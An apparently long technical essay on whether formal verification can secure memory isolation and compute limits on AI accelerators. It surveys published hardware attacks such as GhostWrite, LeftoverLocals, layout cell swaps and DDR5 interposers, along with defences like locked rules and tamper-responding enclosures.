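*When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes an exercise at NVIDIA in which two security researchers attacked firmware that its developers had used SPARK to prove free of run-time errors. They ended up exploiting a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set instead, by disturbing the chip's electrical operation. Moy, who works at AdaCore, takes this as a sign of how well SPARK had protected the software. That seems fair, but the attackers still got in because the proof relied on an assumption that didn't hold. Moy adds that the proof doesn't cover running out of memory either.

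### Huawei's Ascend as a comparison

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a different design for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. It doesn't need a confidential virtual machine, so the host processor and all its software can be hostile. It serves one customer at a time, and the researchers argue that sharing makes little sense for large language models, which filled over 90% of the chip's 32 GB of memory in their tests.

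The host loads the model and the customer's data in encrypted form. When it orders the chip to start, the firmware does the following:

1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the working space. If this fails, it stops.
2. It checks that the model's programs are the right ones in the right order, since the host could otherwise add a task that copies out the weights.
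3. It decrypts the model and data, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the results.
5. It gives the host access to the encrypted results, and overwrites the old input before the host can use that memory again.

The central rule is easy to formalize. For every page *p* of the accelerator's memory:

readable(*p*) → ¬hostaccess(*p*)

Here readable(*p*) means that the page holds unencrypted secrets. The proof would have to cover the three kinds of step that could break this invariant. It would have to show that the firmware never decrypts a page or writes an intermediate result to it while the host can access it, and never gives the host access to a page that still holds secrets. One-step induction would probably be enough for a simplified model of the design.

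Dhar and colleagues provide only an informal security analysis, and a proof about the real chip would be far harder. Modified firmware in the task scheduler enforces the rules, together with a memory manager on a processor that runs a small version of Linux. Even a small Linux kernel is many times larger than xv6. The design also does not cover side channels, such as timing.

The slowdown was below 0.1% for most of the Llama models tested, so this kind of isolation need not make an accelerator slow. But on both this chip and NVIDIA's, firmware that the manufacturer can replace sets the memory rules.

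### The firmware objection

The Berkeley researchers needed nobody's permission to carry out the PMP proof, whereas only NVIDIA has the full manual and source code for an H100. This is a fair objection to using the proof as a model for such products, but the lack of public access prevents independent checking rather than the proof itself.

Updates are a deeper problem because they can change what the GPU's commands mean. The researchers found 1,588 types of command for the GSP, and NVIDIA can redefine any of them in the next driver release. A proof about one release does not cover the next, so each update raises the question of recertification. With PMP, software can change the contents of the registers, but a ratified standard fixes what those contents mean, and a proof about the circuit remains valid whatever the software does.

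Finally, NVIDIA holds the signing key, so it could sign firmware that ignores a compute limit, whether by mistake, for a favoured customer or under government orders. A customer who wants privacy would notice the new hash and could refuse to use the GPU, but an owner trying to escape the limit would willingly install the firmware.

### Smaller firmware and fixed rules

Part of the answer is to move the code that sets the memory rules out of the large resource manager and into a program small enough to verify. There are precedents for this kind of verification. Amazon's *Nitro Isolation Engine* has been verified, including a theorem that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged, and Amazon has released its verification tools as open source. *ACE* (2025), an open-source system that protects virtual machines on embedded RISC-V processors, has a proof of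 memory safety for a core part of its code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a whole kernel that shares memory with a DMA device.

The rest of the GSP's firmware would then need fewer privileges, as vendor firmware does under Miralis. NVIDIA's separation kernel is an obvious place to start, since it already divides the GSP into partitions. NVIDIA would have to publish the kernel's specification, and either publish the code or let evaluators examine it in confidence. A rival state might not accept evaluators NVIDIA had chosen.

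Attestation is much more useful when the program has been verified. If someone proves that a particular binary obeys the rules, and a GPU reports the hash of that binary, a verifier can connect the proof to that GPU. For a compute limit, the GPU itself should refuse to run any other version, because its owner may not want to check. Requiring several parties to sign each update would prevent NVIDIA from approving a new version alone.

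Another answer is to freeze the most important rules at start-up. The GPU's boot code would set the bounds of the protected region and then set a lock, after which the hardware would ignore any further change until the next reset:

locked ∧ ¬reset → bounds′ = bounds

Here bounds′ is the value one clock cycle later. The formula is almost the same as the one for PMP's lock bit, and probably about as easy to prove. A bug in the resource manager could then no longer move the boundary, and an update could move it only after a reset, when the GPU would measure its firmware again. But the operator would have to restart the GPU to change the size of the region.

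The lock would have to apply to the GSP too, because the GSP has full access to the GPU and could otherwise bypass the lock. Page tables, encryption counters and command queues can't be locked because they change constantly while the GPU works, so the code that manages them would still need a proof. Locking suits a few coarse rules, such as the boundary of the protected region or a ban on writing to a budget counter, and a compute limit depends mostly on rules of that kind.

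## Where parallel hardware breaks the comparison

PMPChecker stores no state between accesses, so the Berkeley proof could treat each access independently. The number of harts didn't affect the proof either, because each hart has its own checker and the checkers don't communicate.

An accelerator's permission check can be as simple as RISC-V PMP's, but the hardware around it is harder to reason about. Many units share one memory, and when a rule changes, they still hold old permissions and translations and have accesses in progress.

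### One permission change, step by step

Suppose firmware takes a 4 KiB page of accelerator memory from customer A and gives it to customer B. Changing the permission table may take a single write. After that write, A's work could still affect the page in at least four ways:

- A compute engine's TLB has an entry from before the change, which still gives A access.
- A page-table walker read the old entry just before the change, and stores it in a TLB just after the firmware has cleared that TLB.
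- The copy engine has a write for A that passed the check earlier and is still waiting in a queue. It arrives after B has stored data in the page.
- A cache has a line that A changed but that has not yet gone back to memory. When the cache writes it back, it overwrites B's data.

These cases can all occur even if the checker makes no mistake. The delayed write would even satisfy the complete-mediation formula for the four-requester accelerator, which requires only that the checker granted the access at some earlier time.

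A safe change goes through five steps:

1. Pause. The affected units stop starting new accesses.
2. Update. The firmware writes the new permissions. This has to come before the next step, or a unit could clear its TLB and then reload the old entry.
3. Invalidate. Every TLB drops its entries for the page, every walker abandons its unfinished walks, and every cache writes back its changed lines and drops them.
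4. Wait for every acknowledgement. A unit may acknowledge only when it has no old entries left and its earlier accesses have finished.
5. Resume. The firmware erases the page, waits for the erasure to finish, gives B access and restarts the units.

Operating systems already do part of this with a TLB shootdown, which removes stale entries from all cores. According to *Victima* (2023), a shootdown takes on the order of microseconds, largely because the cores have to interrupt one another. That delay would hardly matter on an accelerator that changes its rules once per customer, but it could considerably slow down one that changes them for every small job.

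The property to prove is that old permissions have no effect once the sequence has finished:

finished ∧ *m* reaches the memory → the current table permits *m*

An invariant about each unit *u* does most of the work:

ack(*u*) → the new table permits every TLB entry, page-table walk and unfinished access of *u*

If no step by any unit can break this invariant, nothing based on the old permissions remains once all the units have acknowledged. The proof also needs a liveness property, because a crashed engine that never acknowledged would block the change forever. The firmware could reset such an engine, provided the reset also cancels its outstanding accesses.

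### Acknowledgements that came too early

The fourth step has failed on real processors. Trusted Firmware's *Advisory TFV-16 (CVE-2026-0995)* describes a fault in early versions of Arm's C1-Pro core. The core's matrix arithmetic unit could access memory after the system had reassigned that memory to a new owner, and possibly overwrite the new owner's data. Marinas and Morse explain in their Linux patch that the core acknowledged the invalidation before the matrix unit's accesses had finished. The patch makes Linux interrupt every affected core that is using the matrix unit, and each core then waits for its own accesses to finish.

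A Linux patch by Donthineni works around a similar fault in NVIDIA's Olympus processor cores by repeating the invalidation, and Android KVM's *arm64* patch does the same for Arm's older Cortex-A76. The A76 fault occurred only in very rare circumstances, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it.

*Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)* (2022) explains that, to complete correctly on Arm processors, a broadcast invalidation must remove the old translation from the TLBs and also cancel unfinished instructions on other cores that have started using it. An accelerator's specification would have to be equally explicit about copy engines and matrix units, which can have far more data in flight.

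Formal proofs only partly address TLB management. *Modal Abstractions for Virtualizing Memory Addresses* (2023) notes that earlier verified operating systems, including multicore versions of seL4 and CertiKOS, assumed that TLB flushing was correct. It names Syeda and Klein's work as the only formal treatment of TLB management. Kaashoek and Zeldovich give a longer list, which includes verified hypervisors such as SeKVM whose proofs cover invalidation across several cores. But these proofs are about software, and they assume that the hardware acknowledges an invalidation only when it has finished, which was not true of the C1-Pro.

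On chips that keep a separate copy of the rules for each core, the copies can also become inconsistent, so memory that one core protects may be open to another. *Pitfalls for Security Isolation in Multi-CPU Systems* (Hoffmann and Tippenhauer, 2025) examined 11 families of microcontrollers with several processors for this weakness and three others. A single checker in front of the memory avoids the inconsistency.

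### The number of possible orderings

Two requesters that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 20!/(10! × 10!) ways, or 184,756. For four requesters, the number is 40!/(10!)^4, or about 4.7 × 10^21. A computer that tried a billion orderings per second would need roughly 150,000 years to try them all.

Many of these orderings pass through the same states. If a state records only how far each requester has got, four requesters have 11^4, or 14,641, states, which a program could check almost instantly. But a hundred requesters have 11^100, which is more than 10^104, even without counting any data. Engineers call this growth state explosion. There are three main ways around it, and a large proof would probably combine them.

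Symbolic methods use formulas to describe whole sets of states. In a proof by induction, the solver checks whether a step by any one requester can break the invariant, starting from any state that satisfies it. With four requesters, there are four kinds of step. If none of them breaks the invariant, no ordering of steps can, because every ordering is a series of these steps. The microcontroller proof by Müller and colleagues used this method and handled millions of state variables, though on a chip without caches.

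A compositional proof gives each block of the chip a contract, proves that the block meets it, and then proves that the contracts together imply the property. A hundred identical compute engines therefore need only one proof that they meet their contract. Lee's proof about a small research GPU is modular in this sense, and the xv6 proof used ownership rules to similar effect for its eight harts and disk controller. The contracts can be circular, for instance if the engines behave correctly only when the interconnect does and vice versa, but the argument is still sound if each block's behaviour in one clock cycle depends only on what the others did in earlier cycles.

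Some proofs hold for any number of units. They typically model one or two units in detail and replace the others with an "environment" that can do anything the contracts allow. If the units are interchangeable, the result applies to all of them. In 2004, Intel engineers Chou, Mannava and Park used this approach on FLASH, a protocol that keeps the caches of many processors consistent. Their proof covers any number of processors, but only for a model of the protocol, not a circuit.

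This kind of proof would be useful even for a chip with a fixed design. NVIDIA's H100 design has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are groups of compute cores, but the main version uses only 132, partly so that NVIDIA can sell chips that have a few defective SMs. Two chips of the same model may therefore have different SMs enabled, and a certificate would have to cover every combination.

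The number of orderings, then, is probably not what stops anyone from proving isolation on an accelerator. Finding the invariants is harder.

### Writes that arrive out of order

A proof can cover every ordering of steps and still rest on the false assumption that all units see writes to memory in the same order. GPUs do not guarantee this. Suppose the firmware overwrites customer A's page with zeros and then sets a flag to show that the page is ready for customer B. If B's program sees the flag before it sees the zeros, it can read A's old data, even though the firmware issued the writes in the right order.

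To prevent this, programmers separate the two writes with a fence, an instruction that makes the first write visible before the second. On NVIDIA GPUs, a fence has a scope, such as one group of threads, the whole GPU, or the whole system including the host. A fence scoped to one GPU does not guarantee this order for a second GPU or the host, so a proof about erasing memory has to state which units the fence must cover.

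NVIDIA has published a formal memory model for PTX, the intermediate instruction set of its GPUs, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite similar models for x86 and RISC-V processors. To cover a permission change, such a model would also have to describe page-table walks and invalidations. *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A* describes both for Arm. Checking one small test case took about 57 seconds under one version of its model and five under another. NVIDIA does not seem to have published an equivalent for its GPUs.

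### Accesses that come from another chip

Links between chips make the problem harder because each chip's checker checks only the accesses that reach it. If chip 1 attaches an identifier to an access and sends it to chip 2, chip 2 cannot verify which engine on chip 1 issued it. Chip 2 could treat all of chip 1 as one requester. This is simple and would be enough for a rule about which chips may work together, but it cannot separate two customers who both use chip 1. Separating them requires a proof that also covers the identifiers on chip 1, and a link that authenticates each message so that nobody can alter it on the way.

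Waiting for every acknowledgement is also awkward across a link, because chip 1 might have lost power or its owner might have unplugged it on purpose. If chip 2 waits indefinitely, the owner can block a rule change. If chip 2 stops waiting, an access issued under the old rules may still arrive.

One solution is to number each version of the rules and include that number in every authenticated message. Chip 2 then rejects any message with an old number, however late it arrives. As with encryption counters, the proof must show that no number is reused, even after a reset. Before switching to the new rules, Chip 2 must also finish or cancel the accesses it has already accepted.

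### GhostWrite: a store that bypassed address translation

A single faulty instruction can defeat complete mediation. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) ran the same short instruction sequences on eight commercial RISC-V cores and compared the results. In less than a second, it found GhostWrite, a fault in T-Head's C910 and C920 cores that lets an ordinary program write chosen bytes to any physical address.

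The fault is in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once and is therefore the part of the core most like an AI accelerator. Certain store instructions treat a virtual address as a physical one, so they bypass the page tables even when those are correct. They also bypass the caches. When a cache had a changed copy of the same data, its later write-back overwrote what GhostWrite had written, which is the same hazard as in the permission change above.

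The researchers could change the operating system's code and the machine-mode firmware on all three C910 boards they tested. They could also use the fault to read any memory, and succeeded in all 20 attempts.

That result might suggest that GhostWrite bypassed PMP as well. OpenSBI's documentation requires a region that protects its firmware from less privileged code, and PMP is the usual way to enforce it. But there is good evidence that standard PMP was not working on these chips in the first place:

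- A start-up log in the Linux mailing-list thread *Add Sipeed Lichee Pi 4A RISC-V board support* shows zero PMP entries. That board has a TH1520 chip, which contains C910 cores.
- fabian-thomas (2024), in *PMP (Physical Memory Protection) on LicheePi4A*, reported being unable to get PMP to work on two boards with the TH1520. The user is apparently the lead researcher on GhostWrite. Another user replied that the chip's PMP is non-standard.
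- Start-up code by Yao Zi (2025) describes a set of undocumented, customized PMP registers on the TH1520 and switches them off before using main memory.

GhostWrite therefore doesn't show that a program can get past a working PMP check, though a program might be able to on another design. Some cores, such as SiFive's U54, cache PMP results in the TLB, and a store instruction that skips the TLB could easily skip those results too.

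The published source code for the C910 leaves out the vector unit, so no proof based on that source could have revealed GhostWrite. Thomas and colleagues also ran Cascade, a leading RTL testing tool, on the published C910 and C906 designs for 14 days without finding the fault.

The only remedy is to disable the vector unit, and doing so slowed memory copying on the C910 by up to 33%. On an AI accelerator, the equivalent would be to disable the circuits that customers pay for. To catch such a fault before manufacture, a proof of complete mediation should start at the memory's ports and trace every path back to its source, because a proof that starts from a list of known instructions could miss an undocumented one.

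### Leakage and disturbance between GPU users

Researchers have found that programs on a GPU can affect each other even when every access obeys the memory rules, and in several cases they have measured the effect.

The simplest case is leftover data. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a fast local memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. The next program was allowed to use that memory, and the mistake was assuming it would be empty. On one AMD card running a language model with seven billion parameters, the flaw leaked about 181 MB per query. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

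Timing is harder to control. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) examines two ways to run several programs on an NVIDIA GPU at once. The first, Multi-Process Service (MPS), can let two programs share an SM, which can make a program up to 100 times slower, according to earlier research. If two programs should each get 50% of the GPU, MPS can assign both to the same half. The second, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), is available only on data-centre GPUs and divides the hardware into fixed partitions, which reduces performance by 6% to 15%.

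Bakita and Anderson wanted programs to meet deadlines, so they did not measure how much information leaked from one program to another. But if one program runs more slowly whenever another is busy, its running time reveals something about the other program's activity.

Partitions reduce this problem but do not necessarily remove it. MIG separates the memory of programs in different partitions, but in 2023 Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that it left the last level of the TLB, which programs use to reach that memory, shared between partitions. They also found that two programs in different partitions could use the shared TLB to send each other messages.

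Disturbance errors are a physical effect in most computer memory, where frequent access to one row of cells can change bits in a neighbouring row. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto caused eight such changes in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. Changing one bit of an image-recognition model's weights reduced its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. Error correction, which is optional on that card, repairs single-bit changes but can slow some AI work by up to 10%. The researchers found no changes on an A100, which uses a different type of memory.

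A normal RTL proof cannot rule this out because it assumes that data in memory changes only when something writes to it. That assumption is much safer for a budget counter kept in a small on-chip memory with error correction, away from the memory that customers' programs use.

### Why access rules do not give noninterference

Unlike an access rule, which applies to individual accesses, noninterference compares pairs of runs. If an accelerator does identical work for customer A in two runs but customer B's secrets differ, everything A can observe, including timing, must be the same in both.

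Even if customers A and B can each access only their own memory, B's data can still leak to A through timing. Suppose B's program reads memory heavily when a secret bit is 1 and stays idle when it is 0. Because A and B share the path to memory, A's reads take 300 clock cycles when B is busy and 200 when B is idle. A can therefore work out the bit by timing its own reads, although every access is permitted. Even a perfect proof about the checker would not cover this 100-cycle difference.

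One remedy is to give each customer fixed time slots on the shared path, whether or not the customer uses them. A's reads would then take the same time in both runs, but B's unused slots would go to waste. Caches, TLBs, queues and the power supply would need the same treatment, since a chip that slows down when it gets hot can also reveal how busy it is. Few commercial cloud providers would accept the loss of performance. Renting each whole accelerator to one customer at a time avoids much of the problem, provided that the chip clears everything between customers.

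### What proofs about GPU programs establish

Formal verification of GPU programs is advancing quickly, but it does not verify the GPU itself. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks GPU programs in which some groups of threads load data while others do arithmetic. If one group fails to wait for another, the program may pass a thousand tests and later give a wrong answer.

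SentryWard covers every possible order of execution without trying each one. It simulates the program once and records which events must wait for which others. It then checks that no other order of execution could change these dependencies. If they never change and no two conflicting accesses can overlap in time, the output depends only on the input. The tool can then compare that output with that of a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library.

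The tool verified 105 of 189 program configurations drawn from 12 libraries and compilers, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Some of its findings led to corrections in widely used software such as vLLM, which runs language models.

These results show that particular programs do what their developers intended, assuming the GPU works as described. The tool also assumes that every write becomes visible to all units immediately, so it would not detect a missing fence. A cloud provider could try to guard against hostile customers by refusing unverified programs, but it would also turn away many honest customers, because the tool handles only programs whose branches and loops do not depend on the data. The provider would also have to trust the software that translates PTX into the GPU's own machine code.

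*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) instead records which path a program takes through its code while it runs. This can reveal that an attacker has diverted the program, but the trusted computing base includes the hardware, the drivers and the operating system. The researchers, most of whom work at NVIDIA, also point out that NVIDIA's GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, so a GPU can run ordinary data as code. PMP's X bit has no counterpart there, and enforcing a rule such as "never execute writable memory" would need new hardware.

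### Limits that need only access control

Many of these problems concern secrecy, and some limits on AI work need very little of it. For example, the chip's owner may already read the total on a budget counter, so a timing leak that reveals it does no harm. Most of the objections do not apply to write protection for the counter, the licence record, the policy code and the list of partner chips, as long as the proof covers every path to the memory and the rules stay fixed while the accelerator is working. Locking the rules until the next reset avoids nearly all the problems with stale permissions.

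A rule restricting which chips may exchange data also works on parallel hardware, but it depends on authenticated links. Each chip only has to verify which chip sent a message, and timing differences between customers don't affect the rule. Two chips meant to be separate might still communicate slowly through a shared component, but training a large model over such a channel would take too long to be practical.

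Proving that a device counts its operations and stops at the limit is harder on parallel hardware, because the count must include the work of every arithmetic unit. But neither proof requires noninterference, and both can use the methods that avoid enumerating orderings.

The signing keys behind claims about training and location must stay secret, and a timing leak could expose one even if no forbidden read occurs. The guarantee processor should therefore have its own memory and cryptographic circuits, shared with no customer. The noninterference proof for Müller and colleagues' microcontroller suggests that a similar proof is realistic for such a small processor.

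Parallel hardware most weakens the protection of a model's weights from other customers on the same chip. Access control can stop direct reads, but a patient attacker can still gather information through shared caches, leftover data and contention. A certifier who checked only the memory rules would have to state that these risks remain.

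## From the verified design to the chip in the data centre

The Berkeley proof covers a FIRRTL file, which must go through several steps to become a working chip in a data centre. Software turns the design into a layout. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, turns the layout into silicon, and other companies add memory, a board and a server. A mistake or a deliberate change at any of these steps can break a limit while the proof stays valid. The owner of the finished chip may also want to remove the limit.

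### From RTL to server

| Step | What can change | Available check | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Designers edit the code after the proof | Rerunning the proof on the final version | The specification and the proof tools |
| Netlist, a list of logic cells and their connections | Software rearranges the logic, and engineers add test circuits | Equivalence checking | The checker, its settings and the description of each cell |
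| Layout | Software places the cells and draws the wires | Comparing the layout with the netlist | The foundry's library of cells |
| Masks, the stencils for printing each layer | The foundry adjusts the shapes, or someone swaps cells | Signed files, mask inspection | The foundry's staff and computers |
| Die | Defects, altered manufacturing steps | Electrical tests of every die, images of a few | The dies that nobody imaged |
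| Package with stacked memory | Extra dies and connections | Electrical tests, X-rays | The memory makers and the packaging company |
| Board | Substituted parts, exposed debug connectors | Inspection, attestation of firmware | The component suppliers |
| Server | Host processor, switches, the owner's modifications | Attestation, visits to the site | Anyone who can open the case |

The checks on the early steps are good. An equivalence checker pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and proves that the logic feeding the two always gives the same value. Chip companies do this routinely, so a proof about the RTL can carry over to the netlist with little extra work.

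Engineers usually add scan chains, which link a chip's registers so that test equipment can load and read them. In test mode, a scan chain could put any value into a permission register. The equivalence check normally assumes that test mode is off, so someone has to confirm that it is off on the finished chip, as with the debug port.

A program checks the layout by working out which cells and wires the drawn shapes form and comparing the result with the netlist. Exact comparison gets much harder once the file reaches the foundry, which alters the shapes to compensate for how light blurs them. A digital signature can show that the file arrived intact, but not what the foundry did with it afterwards.

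### Finding altered cells under a microscope

Most of a layout consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library. One such cell is the inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Somebody who intercepts the layout file, or a single employee with access to it, could swap one cell for another.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well an inspector could find such changes. The researchers removed the silicon from the backs of four chips and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each cell in the images with the design file. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others had to find the differences without knowing where to look.

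The process names in the table, in nanometres (nm), indicate roughly how small a chip's features are.

| Process | Cells | Alterations found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 alterations. It found every cell the researchers had added but missed three of the six they had swapped on the 28 nm chip.

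Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to test whether better pictures would solve the problem. Their improved software found all the original alterations. But the original team had chosen its swaps at random, and a competent attacker would pick cells that look alike.

The researchers therefore compared the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images, for all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. One pair had matching patterns at 90 nm, none at 65 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Sharper images of the same kind would not reliably distinguish the two cells in a matching pair.

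To see how much damage this could do, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a complete Ibex core with PMP. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made every privilege check succeed, so any program could read memory that PMP should protect. They did not manufacture the altered cores. The CHERIoT-Ibex researchers had found a PMP bug in Ibex by formal proof. A proof about the core's RTL would still hold after the swaps, even though the chip would not enforce PMP.

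A simple test would expose this alteration, because a program that tried to read protected memory would succeed. Such tests are cheap enough to run on every finished chip. But an attacker who changed more cells could make the fault appear only after a trigger. If the trigger were a single 64-bit value, testing every possible value at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

Chips also test themselves by running patterns through their circuits and condensing the results into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that an attacker can design an alteration that leaves the signature unchanged. The attacker could also disable any extra circuit that designers add to detect alterations.

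The defence with the lowest overhead is to design without the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from their 28 nm design, with a penalty of less than 0.05% in area, speed and power. An attacker could still swap in an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the one it replaced. Excluding cells helps only against swaps from the library. A malicious foundry could instead change the doping, the impurities that determine how transistors behave, and ordinary images would not show it.

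### Imaging a whole accelerator

Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image just under 1 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors on a die of about 814 mm². Several microscopes could share the work, but the H100's much smaller features would require more detailed images. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, there would be about 245,000 false alarms for every billion cells.

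Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although only one of their libraries was as small as 28 nm. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nm, which is closer to current chips. Four teams with 23 designers in total hardened layouts against tampering while three experts attacked them. Even highly optimized layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it doesn't show how well imaging would work at 7 nm.

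A certifier could save time by imaging only the guarantee processor and the access checker. The images would be good evidence that those blocks are intact, but complete mediation also depends on the wiring from every requester, and that wiring spreads across the die.

The package contains more silicon to check, because an H100's memory consists of stacks of thin dies next to the GPU, each with its own logic die at the bottom. An inspector has to take a stack apart to see its individual cells. X-rays can image a chip in fine detail without destroying it, but so far this requires a synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source.

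The usual inspection method destroys the chip, so it can only provide evidence about other chips like it. An altered mask puts the same change into every die printed from it, so a single sample could reveal it. If someone instead slipped altered chips into a shipment, and they made up 1% of it, an inspector would have to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

### One product name, many products

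A certificate must identify the chip it covers, and chips with the same name can differ. Manufacturers fix bugs by revising the design, which requires new masks. They disable different units on different dies, as NVIDIA does with the H100's SMs. They may also buy stacked memory from several suppliers, and this memory can differ in its logic dies and its resistance to disturbance errors. Two chip revisions, three memory suppliers, four boards and two regional versions would make 48 combinations.

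Regional versions of a chip can differ in the feature a limit depends on. Petrie and Aarne note that the H800, which Chinese companies bought when export controls kept them from buying the H100, has about half the H100's bandwidth on the links between GPUs. A certifier of such a chip would want to know whether the reduction is permanent or new firmware could reverse it.

Whether a claim about linked H100s is true could also depend on the boards and server they are installed in. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a confidential mode for several linked Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. This mode works only in air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four switches, and it leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic. Both generations need a host processor with particular security features.

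Variation between chip versions is less of a problem for proofs than for physical inspection. A proof about the access checker covers every version with the same RTL, as long as the surrounding assumptions still hold, but images of one revision are no evidence about the next revision's masks.

### When the owner is the attacker

Confidential computing usually relies on the company that runs the server not to attack the hardware. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential programs in the cloud, explicitly assumes that the cloud company may attack through the hypervisor but will not tamper with the physical machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, likewise excludes memory-bus attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs from its threat model.

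That assumption is sensible for a cloud company, which could lose its customers if anyone caught it probing their chips. But the owner of a chip with a workload limit has a reason to attack the chip, and can do so in private for as long as it takes.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert from overt attackers. A covert attacker wants to appear compliant, so it can tamper only with chips it can plausibly report as lost, or in ways inspectors would miss. An overt attacker, such as a state that has openly left a treaty, could assign thousands of experts to tampering and accept ruining some chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) plans for an overt attacker, a state trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

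A thief may need to break into only one chip to steal a model's weights, but escaping a limit on large training runs means disabling it on thousands of chips, which helps the defender. If a skilled team could disable the limit on one chip a day, it would need 27 years for 10,000 chips, though 100 teams would need only 100 days. A firmware flaw would be worse for the defender, since the same exploit could work on every chip.

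### Cheap attacks on server processors

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the trusted hardware in servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The first two, WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham), worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

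TEE.fail extended WireTap to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted, and could then sign false reports. They also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, which let them run programs without protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential mode.

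They did not break into the GPU itself. An H100's main memory is inside the package, where an interposer like this one can't reach it, so an owner could not use the attack to rewrite a budget counter there. The attack would be a serious problem for a regulator who relies on signed reports, because a genuine report could come from a chip that isn't doing the work.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

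NVIDIA promises broader protection than Intel or AMD, but depends partly on them to provide it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among the goals of confidential mode, and exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Intel or AMD supplies the encryption for the host's DDR memory, and neither promises that it will withstand an interposer.

Some users have responded by checking where a server is and who controls it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the company Ritual, describes an Intel scheme in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If Google adopted the scheme, a customer who trusts Google's physical security could accept only processors that Google vouches for. The scheme wouldn't help a regulator whose adversary is the owner,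 because the owner would sign the statement.

### Sealed enclosures

The flexHEG proposal is meant to keep the owner out physically. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor in one enclosure. If anyone tampered with it, the device would erase its secrets and blow a large number of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the accelerator.

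A weaker version is tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can tell if somebody has opened it. Seals and cameras might be enough, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years. This suits a covert attacker, who fears detection. Against an overt one, the enclosure has to be tamper-responding and disable the chip before the attacker reaches the circuits:

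1. A fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and cutting it changes its electrical properties.
2. Sensors monitor the mesh as well as temperature, radiation and voltage. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.
3. When a sensor raises the alarm, a controller erases the keys and disables the accelerator, for instance by sending a surge of voltage through it.

A formal proof could cover part of the third step:

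alarm → keys′ = 0

Here keys′ is the contents of the key memory one clock cycle later. Only experiments can show how reliably the sensors raise the alarm when someone drills into the wall.

Another option is to derive a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This requires no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack in progress. If the key's only use is to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every chip.

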